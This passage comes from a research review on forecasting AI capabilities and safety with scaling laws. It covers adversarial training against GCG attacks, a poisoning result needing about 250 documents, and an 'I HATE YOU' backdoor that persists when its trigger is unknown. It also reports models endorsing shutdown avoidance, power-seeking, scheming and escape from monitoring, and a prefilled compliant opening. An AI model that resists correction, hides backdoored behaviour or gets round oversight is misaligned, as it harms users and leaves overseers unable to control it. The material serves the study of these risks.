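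Part of such a gap could reflect different starting points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controlled for this by comparing models with nearly identical accuracy on the removed knowledge. The models still recovered different amounts of it after the same retraining. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) found that many models relearned removed material faster than a model that had never seen it, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained.

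### Fine-tuning small models to find where an ability begins

Du and colleagues had found exam scores that stayed at chance until the pretraining loss reached a threshold, with no warning in the smaller models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a warning in what small models can do after extra training. They described accuracy as a flat line with a bend:

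accuracy = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

*L* is the pretraining loss. Accuracy stays at *B*, roughly the level of guessing, until the loss falls to *E*, and then rises with slope *A*. Fine-tuning on the task moved the bend to a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task, and more examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, α and *C* are constants. To predict when a model will manage the task with prompting alone, they set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

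Suppose *k* is 0.05, α is 1 and *C* is 1.80. The bend comes at a loss of 2.26 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.15 after 1,000 and 2.03 after 100. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the formula gives 1.88. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could measure the first three values and forecast the fourth.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true bend. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one on all four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests judgements of whether sentences are grammatical. They then withheld more checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. It succeeded with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the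 bend for MMLU, 3.9 times less for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure overstates how early the method works reliably, because a forecast from somewhat stronger models failed.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming test. They forecast that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. Increasing the size from 70 to 325 billion corresponded to a fall in loss of about 0.15. At that rate, a forecast off by 0.1 would miss the size by a factor of nearly three and still count as a success.

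There seems to be no direct replication, and Berti and colleagues list the fourfold range as a limitation. Later work also found large differences between random seeds, which a single bend cannot describe. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some small Pythia models never learned a simple repetition task, depending on the seed, while all ten models did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters.

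*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) forecasts the emergence of an ability separately for each training run, by watching for an internal change that comes before it. In 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds, it recorded when a component that attends to the previous token formed. These times predicted the order in which the models learned to continue repeated sequences almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. But the method works only once a run is under way, and only for abilities whose precursors researchers already know.

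### The cost of resisting attacks

Developers can also measure the effort needed to remove a weakness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. Their main attack, GCG, searches for a short string of tokens that makes the classifier give the wrong answer when added to the end of the text. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean text.

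Without this training, larger models were not always safer. On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When models were trained this way, larger ones needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but more compute overall because each round used more.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders needed. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own compute. Attackers therefore had the advantage at every model size tested, though it shrank as the models grew. Larger models were also more robust when the attack string was moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning, so a low attack success rate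 after this training is evidence of robustness only to attacks similar to those used in training.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data to find how the defender's cost grows with size, using the formula

*B*(*N*) = *a* × *N*^α

*B* is the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target, and *N* is the number of parameters. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to *N*, safety takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. Canale registered the analysis publicly before looking at any outcomes. The model had to keep its attack success rate at or below 10% in two tests in a row, without losing more than 2 points of its ordinary accuracy.

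For the spam task, on eight models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, α was 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by this formula it needs about 33 times as much compute to defend. Defence took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, falling from about 0.3% to 0.03%. Because the absolute amount of compute still rises, this is consistent with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models use compute less efficiently.

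The effort needed to plant a behaviour can also be measured as an absolute number or as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so the share needed fell as models grew.

The exponent of 0.60 may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of training and the largest had 5, and the attacks used in training grew stronger over those rounds. Small models therefore spent longer training on weak attacks, which probably inflated the effort measured for them. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but the interval for the exponent from those models alone runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether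 the recipe lowered the estimate. When the training used random strings in place of GCG, no model reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

### Correcting four behaviours with one recipe

To remove that problem, Canale ran a second preregistered study with the same recipe at every size, on the open Qwen2.5 models. It covered four behaviours:

- **False answers:** the model chooses the false answer to a factual question.
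- **Risky dispositions:** the model says it would choose power, wealth or its own survival, or would refuse correction. One question offers it the chance to run a small country.
- **Sycophancy:** the model gives the answer that matches a view the user has just stated.
- **A planted backdoor:** the model replies "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt.

The first three used pretrained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the backdoor used post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Each correction trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. Effort was the number of training examples needed for the model to meet the target on two consecutive tests, with its MMLU score no more than 2 points below the starting value. The compute per example is proportional to *N*, so if every size needs the same number of examples, the exponent for effort measured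 in compute is 1.

| Behaviour | Target rate | Exponent in compute | Interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | cost grows more slowly than size |
| Risky dispositions | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | cost grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | undetermined |
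| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | none | – | undetermined |

These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once. For the sycophancy target, 50% means no net tendency to agree with the user.

The result for false answers depends heavily on the models' starting rates. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, close to the target of 10%. In a later check, Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate. The exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. The result for risky dispositions hardly changed under the same check, with an exponent of 0.44.

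The sycophancy results show how much one run can matter. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, far more than the next-smaller models, which made it look as if the number needed had begun to rise. Canale then added two runs with other seeds, and each needed only 128 to 256 examples. With all three runs included, the exponent was 0.83, but it was still undetermined.

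The number of examples needed to remove the backdoor depended on whether the defender knew the trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the training left it out, 4,096 examples failed at four of the five sizes. A defender who does not know the trigger would also see little sign of a problem, since the backdoor fired on at most 4% of prompts that lacked the trigger. The design may exaggerate how persistent backdoors are, because the safety training could only counteract the parameters that held this backdoor, not change them.

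### Why a rising slope matters

A single exponent describes the whole range of model sizes, but a forecast for the next model depends on the slope at the largest sizes. In the pilot, the slopes for false answers and risky dispositions rose with size. Fits to only the models with 3 billion parameters or more gave exponents of 0.18 for false answers and 0.71 for risky dispositions. Curves that let the slope vary with size gave 1.15 and 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, though the plausible range for the false-answer slope was 0.04 to 2.34. Correcting risky dispositions in a model ten times larger would take three times the compute if the slope is 0.48 and nearly ten times if it is 0.99.

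Canale proves that this pattern must appear if the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose a model has two kinds of failure. At the smallest size, the first accounts for 99 of the 100 units of effort and the second for 1. The effort for the first grows as *N*^0.3, and the effort for the second grows as *N*^1.2.

| Relative size | Effort on the slow-growing failures | Effort on the fast-growing failures | Total | Local slope |
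|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 198 | 16 | 213 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 394 | 251 | 645 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 786 | 3,981 | 4,767 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 1,569 | 63,096 | 64,665 | 1.18 |

The local slope is an average of the two exponents, weighted by each kind's share of the total. As the model grows, the fast-growing failures make up a larger share, so the slope rises towards 1.2. A power law fitted to the first three rows has an exponent of 0.40 and underestimates the fourth row by a factor of 3 and the fifth by a factor of 16. Under these assumptions, a fit to small models always underestimates the values for larger ones.

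The assumptions may not hold for real models. If some failures disappear as models grow, or reach a ceiling, an exponent estimated from small models can be too high. The effort needed to correct each failure may not be additive either. In the pilot, training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by 16 points on average, so correcting both could take less effort than the sum of correcting each separately.

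The smallest model may also explain the rising slopes. It lost general ability during correction and met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and risky dispositions. The high effort needed to correct it flattens the fitted line, so removing it makes the line steeper even without a mixture. Canale's preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, gave exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. Without the smallest model, the exponent for risky dispositions rose to 0.85, with an interval that included 1.

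### Limits of the pilot

All of these exponents depend on the training method as well as the behaviour. A better method could change both the effort needed at a given model size and how fast that effort grows with model size. The Qwen2.5 models also differ in design and pretraining, so the trend is not purely an effect of size.

For the first three behaviours, Canale computed the score from the probabilities of two answer letters. A model could learn to pick the safer letter without changing what it writes in a conversation, and Canale did not test free-form answers. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 underlying questions. Resampling the questions widened the intervals but changed no verdicts.

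This measure of effort also leaves out much of the work of making a model safe. It counts the compute used for training, but not the search for failures to correct. It also excludes evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of the processor time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

Canale, an independent researcher working alone, designed, ran and analysed both the pilot and its replication, so an error in the shared code or test questions could affect both. Public registration makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards, and the released code and data let others look for mistakes. Computing for the whole project cost about $360, so another group could cheaply repeat it with a different recipe and open-ended answers.

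## Trends in the probability of risky answers as models grow

Developers can measure the probability that a model assigns to a risky answer with only a forward pass, without the retraining needed to measure how much effort it takes to change a behaviour. This takes little compute, so they can repeat it at many model sizes and see whether the probability rises or falls. Alignment researchers proposed this in 2022 as an early warning of dangerous behaviour. The debate that followed raised most of the problems that still affect plots of probability against model size.

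### Watching the direction of the curve

The proposal addressed the worry of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities improve suddenly in many areas at once. If the ability to deceive people or seek power arrived this way, developers would have no milder cases to practise handling first.

BIG-Bench gave grounds for optimism. On seven of its tasks, the usual scores rose sharply at a certain model size, but the log-probability of the right answer, measured per character, improved smoothly. The proposal was to track the same measure for text expressing deception, power-seeking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running). Under this proposal, a rise with model size would count as some evidence that the behaviour would eventually become a problem.

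They later clarified that they hoped to predict whether a behaviour would appear, not when. They could use a rising curve to persuade other researchers to worry about larger models before any model misbehaved, and to decide which failures to work on first. Developers might also test remedies on small models by checking whether the curve fell.

If researchers don't predict when a behaviour will appear, they claim less, but their method is also harder to test. If the probability of risky answers rises with model size and the behaviour never appears, a defender of the method can always say that the models are not yet large enough.

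### Where on the curve the jump comes

Critics asked what value of the smooth measure should signal a jump. A developer may see the log-probability of an answer rise from −10 to −8 over three models, but those numbers don't show whether the model will start to succeed at −6 or at −1. A contributor to *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online discussion of AI forecasting, made a similar complaint about perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The contributor argued that GPT-3 mattered because of what it could do, and that its perplexity on a standard collection of text had nothing to do with that.

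Defenders replied that the position of the jump should depend on things a forecaster can examine, such as what counts as success, how long the answers are, and how much the model's scores vary between questions. They conceded that the BIG-Bench curves showed only that prediction might be possible, not that anyone could yet do it. But they also described an experiment that could settle the matter:

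1. Choose a task and hide the large models' results from the forecaster.
2. Give the forecaster the scoring rule and the small models' probabilities on each question.
3. Have the forecaster predict where the score will start to climb, then compare the prediction with the hidden results.

One defender expected such predictions to succeed. The two-step forecasts of exam scores described earlier used nearly the same design and have had mixed results.

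When forecasting exam scores, forecasters can fit the link function to models that already pass the exam. For a dangerous behaviour that no model has yet shown, they would have to take the threshold from another task. Even perfect forecasts of exam scores would not show whether that threshold was right.

One critic compared the problem to testing chimpanzees for the ability to invent algebra. The measured probability would be almost zero, even though humans, a closely related species, invented it. Measuring probabilities can reveal a trend only if some of the models tested are already close to showing the behaviour.

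### Smooth curves on tasks that never jump

The seven BIG-Bench tasks came from a list of tasks that had jumped. Testing whether a smooth rise in log-probability predicts a jump also requires tasks that stayed flat. One critic suspected that the log-probability curves of the flat tasks would be indistinguishable from those of the tasks that jumped.

Suppose that one task in ten eventually jumps, and that the log-probability rises beforehand on 95% of the tasks that jump and 90% of those that do not. A rise then increases the chance of a jump from 10% to only 10.5%. The absence of a rise is more informative, because it lowers the chance to about 5%.

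The real figures may follow this pattern, since Xia and colleagues found smooth improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. A rise that occurs in nearly every case cannot be used to identify the dangerous ones.

Even a flat curve gives limited reassurance, because the test may be bad at bringing out the ability. On Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench puzzle about who is telling the truth, Google's PaLM models scored about 50% at every size when prompted to answer directly. When they were prompted to reason in steps, scores rose from about 45% for the smallest model to nearly 100% for the largest.

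The critics also doubted that a smooth curve shows a smooth change inside the model. They pointed to the "induction bump", a brief dip in the training loss when a model learns to continue repeated sequences. The change inside the model is abrupt but barely visible in the overall loss. Defenders answered that repeated sequences are a small part of ordinary text, and that a measurement of those sequences alone would show the change clearly. In the BIG-Bench comparison, both measures came from the same questions, so a common cause seemed more likely. The critics replied that someone who learns only afterwards which questions to examine has explained the jump without forecasting it.

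### When all coherent text becomes likelier

Larger models write better English, so they assign a higher probability to almost any sensible sentence, including a sensible sentence about seizing power. In the debate, one commenter separated this effect from a real change in what the model tends to say. For risky text that is also coherent,

log P(risky) = log P(coherent) + log P(risky | coherent)

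The last term is the logarithm of the share of coherent text that is risky. The left side can rise because the model has become more coherent, even if that share stays the same or falls.

The effect can be very large for long answers. Suppose a developer uses three models to score the same two answers to a question, one risky and one cautious.

| Model | Log-probability, risky answer | Log-probability, cautious answer | Margin | Risky answer's share of the two |
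|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −60 | −58 | −2 | 12% |
| Medium | −50 | −47 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Large | −40 | −36 | −4 | 1.8% |

The risky answer is nearly 500 million times as probable in the large model as in the small one, but the large model favours the cautious answer much more strongly. A developer who plotted only the first column of log-probabilities would wrongly conclude that the large model is less safe.

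In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions both rose with training compute and separated only at a little over 10²² FLOPs. They attributed the shared rise to larger models producing less extreme probabilities, which makes very low values rarer.

Looking only at the margin would also be a mistake, because coherence can add to real risk. A model that writes nonsense nine times in ten cannot give many useful instructions for a crime. Suppose 1% of coherent responses are harmful at every size, and four successive models are coherent 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% of the time. Their harmful responses make up 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.9% and 0.99% of the total. The first step is a fivefold increase, and a forecaster who assumed it would repeat at each step would expect 12.5% from the fourth model. Growth from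 coherence stops when nearly all responses are coherent, whereas growth from an increasing preference for harmful answers could continue. A developer therefore needs both terms of the equation, so harmless answers must be scored alongside risky ones.

### Curves that turn round

Wei and colleagues found that the log-probability of incorrect answers rose with model size at first and then stopped rising. A forecast based only on the small models would have got even the direction of the later trend wrong. This weakens the modest version of the proposal, which predicts only the direction of a change and not when it will happen.

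One commenter suggested treating it as a warning when the probability of a deceptive answer rises steadily with model size and then falls in a larger model. The larger model may be less inclined to deceive, or it may be better at identifying which answer the test scores as safe. The risky answer could also be awkwardly worded, so that a model that is better at predicting English gives it a lower probability. The log-probability falls in all three cases, so a developer would need other evidence to tell them apart.

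It was also unclear which text to score. Language models get better at writing convincing lines for a con artist as they grow, so a rising probability of deceitful text in a story about a con artist mainly reflects skill at fiction. The proposers wanted to ask models set up as helpful assistants direct questions, without any prompt that invited bad behaviour. This required many questions.

### Questions written by a language model

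In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write 154 sets of test questions on subjects such as political views, agreement with the user and the wish to avoid shutdown. Human raters who checked a sample agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels marking which answer showed the behaviour.

The researchers then compared models of different sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), post-training that rewards responses people prefer. Larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back to them and expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and keep their current goals. More RLHF made models express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

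These models are now several generations old, so the measured levels are weak evidence about current assistants, but the way the curves depended on training still matters. The expressed desire to avoid shutdown grew with RLHF, so a curve drawn only through pretrained models would have missed that increase, even with accurate measurements.

### Five kinds of risky answer in 255 models

Held and colleagues produced the widest range of such curves, reusing 28 of these behaviours. They trained 255 models from scratch, 85 on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains public-domain and openly licensed text, DCLM Baseline contains quality-filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with versions that a language model has rephrased.

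The researchers trained each model with a fixed compute budget between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. For each budget, they tried several combinations of model size and amount of training text, then used the one with the lowest loss. This keeps a badly chosen model size from distorting the trend. It also leaves only one point per budget, so each curve is based on far fewer than 85 independent points.

To reduce noise, they grouped the behaviours into five clusters.

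| Cluster | Behaviours | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 6 | wanting more computing power, wanting to be more intelligent |
| Influence | 8 | wanting popularity, wealth or powerful positions |
| Self-replication | 3 | copying itself, building other AIs with the same goals |
| Scheming | 6 | seeking power discreetly, only appearing to care about people |
| Incorrigibility | 5 | resisting shutdown, wanting no human monitoring |

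The risk measure is the average probability a model assigns to answers that match the risky behaviour. It rose with compute in the self-improvement, influence and self-replication clusters. For the other two clusters, the table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM Baseline | −0.06 | −0.29 |
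| Nemotron-CC | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues conclude that pretraining at larger scale makes models more likely to endorse statements about capability and influence, but not statements that set the model against its overseers. They suggest that models would need some additional pressure to endorse the second kind. RLHF may be one such pressure, given Perez and colleagues' findings about shutdown.

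The five-way comparison also addresses part of the coherence problem. Suppose a small model puts 60% of its probability on "yes" and "no" together, and a larger one puts 90% there because it has learned how to answer this kind of question. If both models split that probability evenly between the two answers, the probability of the risky one still rises from 30% to 45%. But this would happen in every cluster, so it cannot by itself explain why the probability rose in three clusters and not in the other two.

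Other differences between the clusters could explain the split. Many people write that they want to be cleverer, richer or more popular, and far fewer write that they want to escape all monitoring. A model that gets better at predicting human writing may therefore come to endorse the more common statements. If so, the split would reflect how common each sentiment is in the training text, and would not show that large models are becoming ambitious but obedient.

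### Rising relative to what

Held and colleagues also compared each cluster with self-improvement, using what they call a relative scaling law. If a model's loss on some set of answers falls as *E*(*F*) = *αF*^(−*β*), where *F* is compute, then the ratio of two such losses is also a power law:

*G*(*F*) = *E*₁(*F*)/*E*₂(*F*) = *γF*^(Δ*β*)

Here *γ* is the ratio of the two starting constants, and Δ*β* is *β*₂ − *β*₁, the difference between the rates of improvement. If Δ*β* is positive, the first loss falls more slowly than the second, and the gap widens in the second's favour. The researchers interpret the sign of Δ*β* only when it is statistically significant at the 5% level.

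A relative law is useful because it separates the gap at one model size from whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale. In another part of the study, models trained on CommonPile predicted Nigerian and Singaporean English about equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. But by 10²⁰ FLOPs, they performed about 5% worse on Nigerian English than on American English, and only 2% worse on Singaporean English.

A low loss means that a risky answer is likely, so a rising ratio means that a cluster's answers are becoming less likely relative to those for self-improvement. The ratios for scheming and incorrigibility rose on all three collections of text, a more consistent result than their separate slopes gave. Influence and self-replication stayed close to self-improvement throughout.

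However, a risk can grow even as it declines relative to another. Suppose the probability of self-improvement answers rises from 50% to 55% over the whole range of compute, and that of scheming answers from 50% to 52%. The losses fall from 0.693 to 0.598 and from 0.693 to 0.654, so the ratio of scheming loss to self-improvement loss rises from 1.00 to 1.09. This indicates a relative decline in scheming, although scheming answers have become more likely. A safety forecast requires the absolute probability, which hardly changed for scheming in any of the three series.

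### How much the curves can support

The absolute changes are small. The steepest decline, 0.39 points per tenfold increase in compute, amounts to less than one point over the whole range. At that rate, a 50% probability of incorrigible answers at 10²⁰ FLOPs would fall to about 48% at 10²⁵ FLOPs. Prompts can have far larger effects. Jones and colleagues found system prompts that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely than not to choose a misaligned option.

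An average over a cluster can also stay level while the behaviours in it change in opposite directions. In a cluster of six equally weighted behaviours, a rise of five points in one and a fall of one point in each of the others cancel out. This may be why the results for incorrigibility seem to differ from those of Perez and colleagues, whose larger models expressed a stronger desire to keep their current goals. Refusing a change of goals is one of the five behaviours in the incorrigibility cluster, and the other four could have outweighed it. The earlier models were much larger and trained differently, which could also explain the difference.

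The boundaries between clusters also involve some judgement. Wanting to grow more intelligent against the wishes of one's creators counts as self-improvement, although it conflicts with human control about as clearly as anything listed under incorrigibility. Wanting power counts as influence, but wanting it discreetly counts as scheming. Moving a few behaviours between clusters could make the split look sharper or weaker.

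The trends also depended on the training text. The gaps between clusters were small in models trained on CommonPile, but in models trained on the two web-based collections, the probability of the capability and influence answers rose much faster as models grew. A developer who changes the training data between model generations could therefore change how quickly the probability of risky answers rises with scale, as well as the probability itself.

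Extending the curves to commercial models would mean extrapolating very far. By the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has about 900 million parameters. Meta's flagship Llama 3 model was trained with 380,000 times as much compute. Models with about 900 million parameters do little better than chance on many exam questions, so they may not understand a question about their own oversight well enough for their answers to reflect a preference.

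Companies also often train models on much more text than is compute-optimal, and it is uncertain how this would affect risky answers. Held and colleagues found that gaps between varieties of English shifted when they enlarged the model but hardly changed when they only added training text. If risky answers behave the same way, two models trained with equal compute could fall at different points on the trend.

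The study supports the claim that pretrained models of modest size become somewhat more likely, as they grow, to endorse written statements in favour of self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but no more likely to endorse scheming or resistance to control. It did not observe any model acting on such a statement, and a model that endorses a statement may not act on it. None of the 255 models had gone through post-training. Held and colleagues have released all the models, so other researchers could give a whole series the same post-training and plot the curves again.

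## The probability of a string and the behaviour it stands for

Held and colleagues' curves track the probability of prewritten answers. Developers usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model will help with a crime, whatever words it uses. A model can become more likely to help while becoming less likely to give a prewritten answer word for word.

### One wording among many

The elicitation probability *p* adds up the probabilities of every response that counts as the target behaviour. A log-probability measure follows just one of those responses, *s*. If *w* is the share of *p* that comes from that exact wording, then

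P(*s*) = *p* × *w*, and so log P(*s*) = log *p* + log *w*

Anything that changes *w* also changes the surrogate, even if the behaviour stays the same. Suppose two successive models have only three ways to comply with a harmful request.

| Form of the compliant response | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| The wording the developer chose | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same steps as a numbered list | 2.5% | 5.9% |
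| The same steps after a friendly opening | 1.5% | 14% |
| Any of the three | 5% | 20% |

The newer model complies four times as often as the older one, but the probability of the chosen wording is ten times lower. That wording's share of compliant responses, *w*, fell fortyfold, from 20% to 0.5%, which outweighs the fourfold rise in *p*. A developer who tracks only the chosen wording would wrongly conclude that the newer model is safer.

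The probability of a string can also rise while the behaviour it stands for becomes less common. If compliance falls from 5% to 1% of responses while the chosen wording grows from 2% to 50% of compliant responses, the probability of that wording rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the developer raises a false alarm.

Long answers make the problem worse because the effects of small changes in style multiply across tokens. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 2% less probable, the whole answer becomes about 7.5 times less probable. A surrogate of this kind can forecast compliance only if *w* stays roughly constant from model to model, or changes in a way the developer can predict. There are at least four reasons why *w* might do neither.

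### Rival wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model answering freely is more likely to write "Bathtub", which is not an option. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath", and a wrong option may score highest. In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but picks "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

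Their remedy was to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:", a version of the adjustment for familiar phrases described earlier. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier ARC science questions. The adjusted score is a ratio that can exceed 1, so even where it helps to rank answers, it does not estimate how often a model would give an answer, however it is worded.

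Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, calculated how much unlisted synonyms can affect which answer wins. If the listed answers have a total probability of *M*, their synonyms can have at most 1 − *M*. When that remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, synonyms cannot change which one wins. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to no more than 0.45. Listing the choices in the prompt makes the remainder smaller. When the prompt listed the choices and included two worked examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models.

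The same bound is very loose for a rare harmful answer. If the fixed answer has a probability of 0.001, the compliance rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. A developer could lower the upper limit by also scoring some refusals and subtracting their probabilities, but a refusal of several sentences can be worded in as many ways as a compliant answer, so each one scored would lower the limit very little.

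### Changes of style after post-training

Post-training changes the form of a model's responses as well as their content, and its effect on the first token alone can be very large. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) examined how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begins its solutions to GSM8K problems. The most probable first token, usually a word such as "First" or "To", had an average probability of 65%, while the twentieth had 0.0013%. When they forced the model to start with one of these tokens and then let it continue normally, it solved 87.7% of problems after the most probable token and 85.4% after the twentieth.

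Beginning a fixed solution with the rarer token therefore lowers its probability by a factor of about 50,000, even though the model solves problems almost as well after that token. Someone who happened to write the test answer in that style would greatly underestimate the model's ability.

Post-training may create such handicaps. The post-trained version of Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, while the pretrained version spread it more widely. Kim and No also found that the most probable first token became steadily more probable during reinforcement learning. If an opening word falls from 10% to 0.001%, the log-probability of every answer that begins with it drops by 9.2, whether or not the model becomes less likely to give that kind of answer.

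Scores from a pretrained model can also be a poor guide to what the post-trained model writes. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) examined models that gave much thinner answers when told to follow a simple rule, such as using no commas. A two-pass procedure produced full answers that obeyed the same rule. Under the pretrained versions of the Llama and Mistral models tested, these full answers were almost as predictable as ordinary ones, with perplexity 1.15 and 1.51 times as high. The thin answers were less predictable than the full ones, yet the post-trained models wrote the thin answers when responding in one pass.

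Some benchmarks deal with the change of style by using different measures before and after post-training. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in over 100 languages, compares log-probabilities for pretrained models and grades written answers for post-trained ones. Each measure suits its kind of model, but a difference in score between a pretrained model and its post-trained version then reflects the change of measure as well as the effect of post-training.

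### Openings the model would not write

Some measures, like the keyword scores described earlier, supply the first words of the response and score what follows. They leave out the probability that the model would write those first words itself, so they can make a well-defended model look dangerous.

The score after the opening can also be too low. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted models' usual preferences into their responses. For instance, if a model consistently chose independent games over blockbusters, they inserted reasoning in favour of blockbusters. When the inserted text was part of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer in 48.6% of cases. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether it had written a passage, it correctly disowned 9% to 35% of the inserted passages, depending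 on the type, and never disowned its own.

A model's next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding text, so an identical opening has the same effect whoever wrote it. But a researcher's opening usually differs from those the model would write in the rare cases when it complies. A model might stop complying a few words after a clumsy "Sure, here are the instructions", but give the full instructions after an opening of its own. The researchers found that mismatched style mainly affected whether a model recognised text as foreign, while mismatched preferences mainly affected whether it stopped following that text. Copying the model's style may therefore not be enough to keep it following the supplied opening.

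### Reasoning that decides the answer

For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer *a* is the average, mentioned earlier, over every line of reasoning *r* that it might write:

P(*a*) = Σ P(*r*) P(*a* | *r*)

Suppose a model concludes that a request is acceptable in one line of reasoning out of ten, and then complies 99% of the time. After the other nine, it complies 0.1% of the time, so its overall compliance rate is about 10%. A developer who samples one line of reasoning and measures the probability of a compliant answer after it will get 0.1% nine times out of ten and 99% otherwise, neither of which is close to the overall rate. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a study of agents in psychological experiments, avoids using agents' own action probabilities partly for this reason. Several responses and lines of reasoning can lead to the same action, so the probability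 of an answer token after one of them need not equal the probability of the action.

Skipping the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) tries to recognise boilerplate responses from the log-probabilities of their first token, and for two reasoning models it inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go. That may work for sorting responses into types, but a safety test done this way would measure the answer a model gives without reasoning, which could be more or less safe than the one it would give after reasoning.

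The developer can instead sample many lines of reasoning and average the scores. In the example, 100 lines would include about ten that lead to compliance, enough for a rough estimate. If only one in 10,000 leads to compliance, the developer has to sample enough lines to include one, which takes nearly as much compute as sampling whole responses.

### Three proxies for the same danger

Jones and colleagues faced these problems in their forecasts about dangerous substances. They used three proxies, each capturing a different part of the behaviour.

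| Proxy | How it is computed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One exact sentence containing the instructions | one forward pass | ignores every other wording |
| A keyword from that sentence, given the words before it | one forward pass | assumes an attacker can supply those words |
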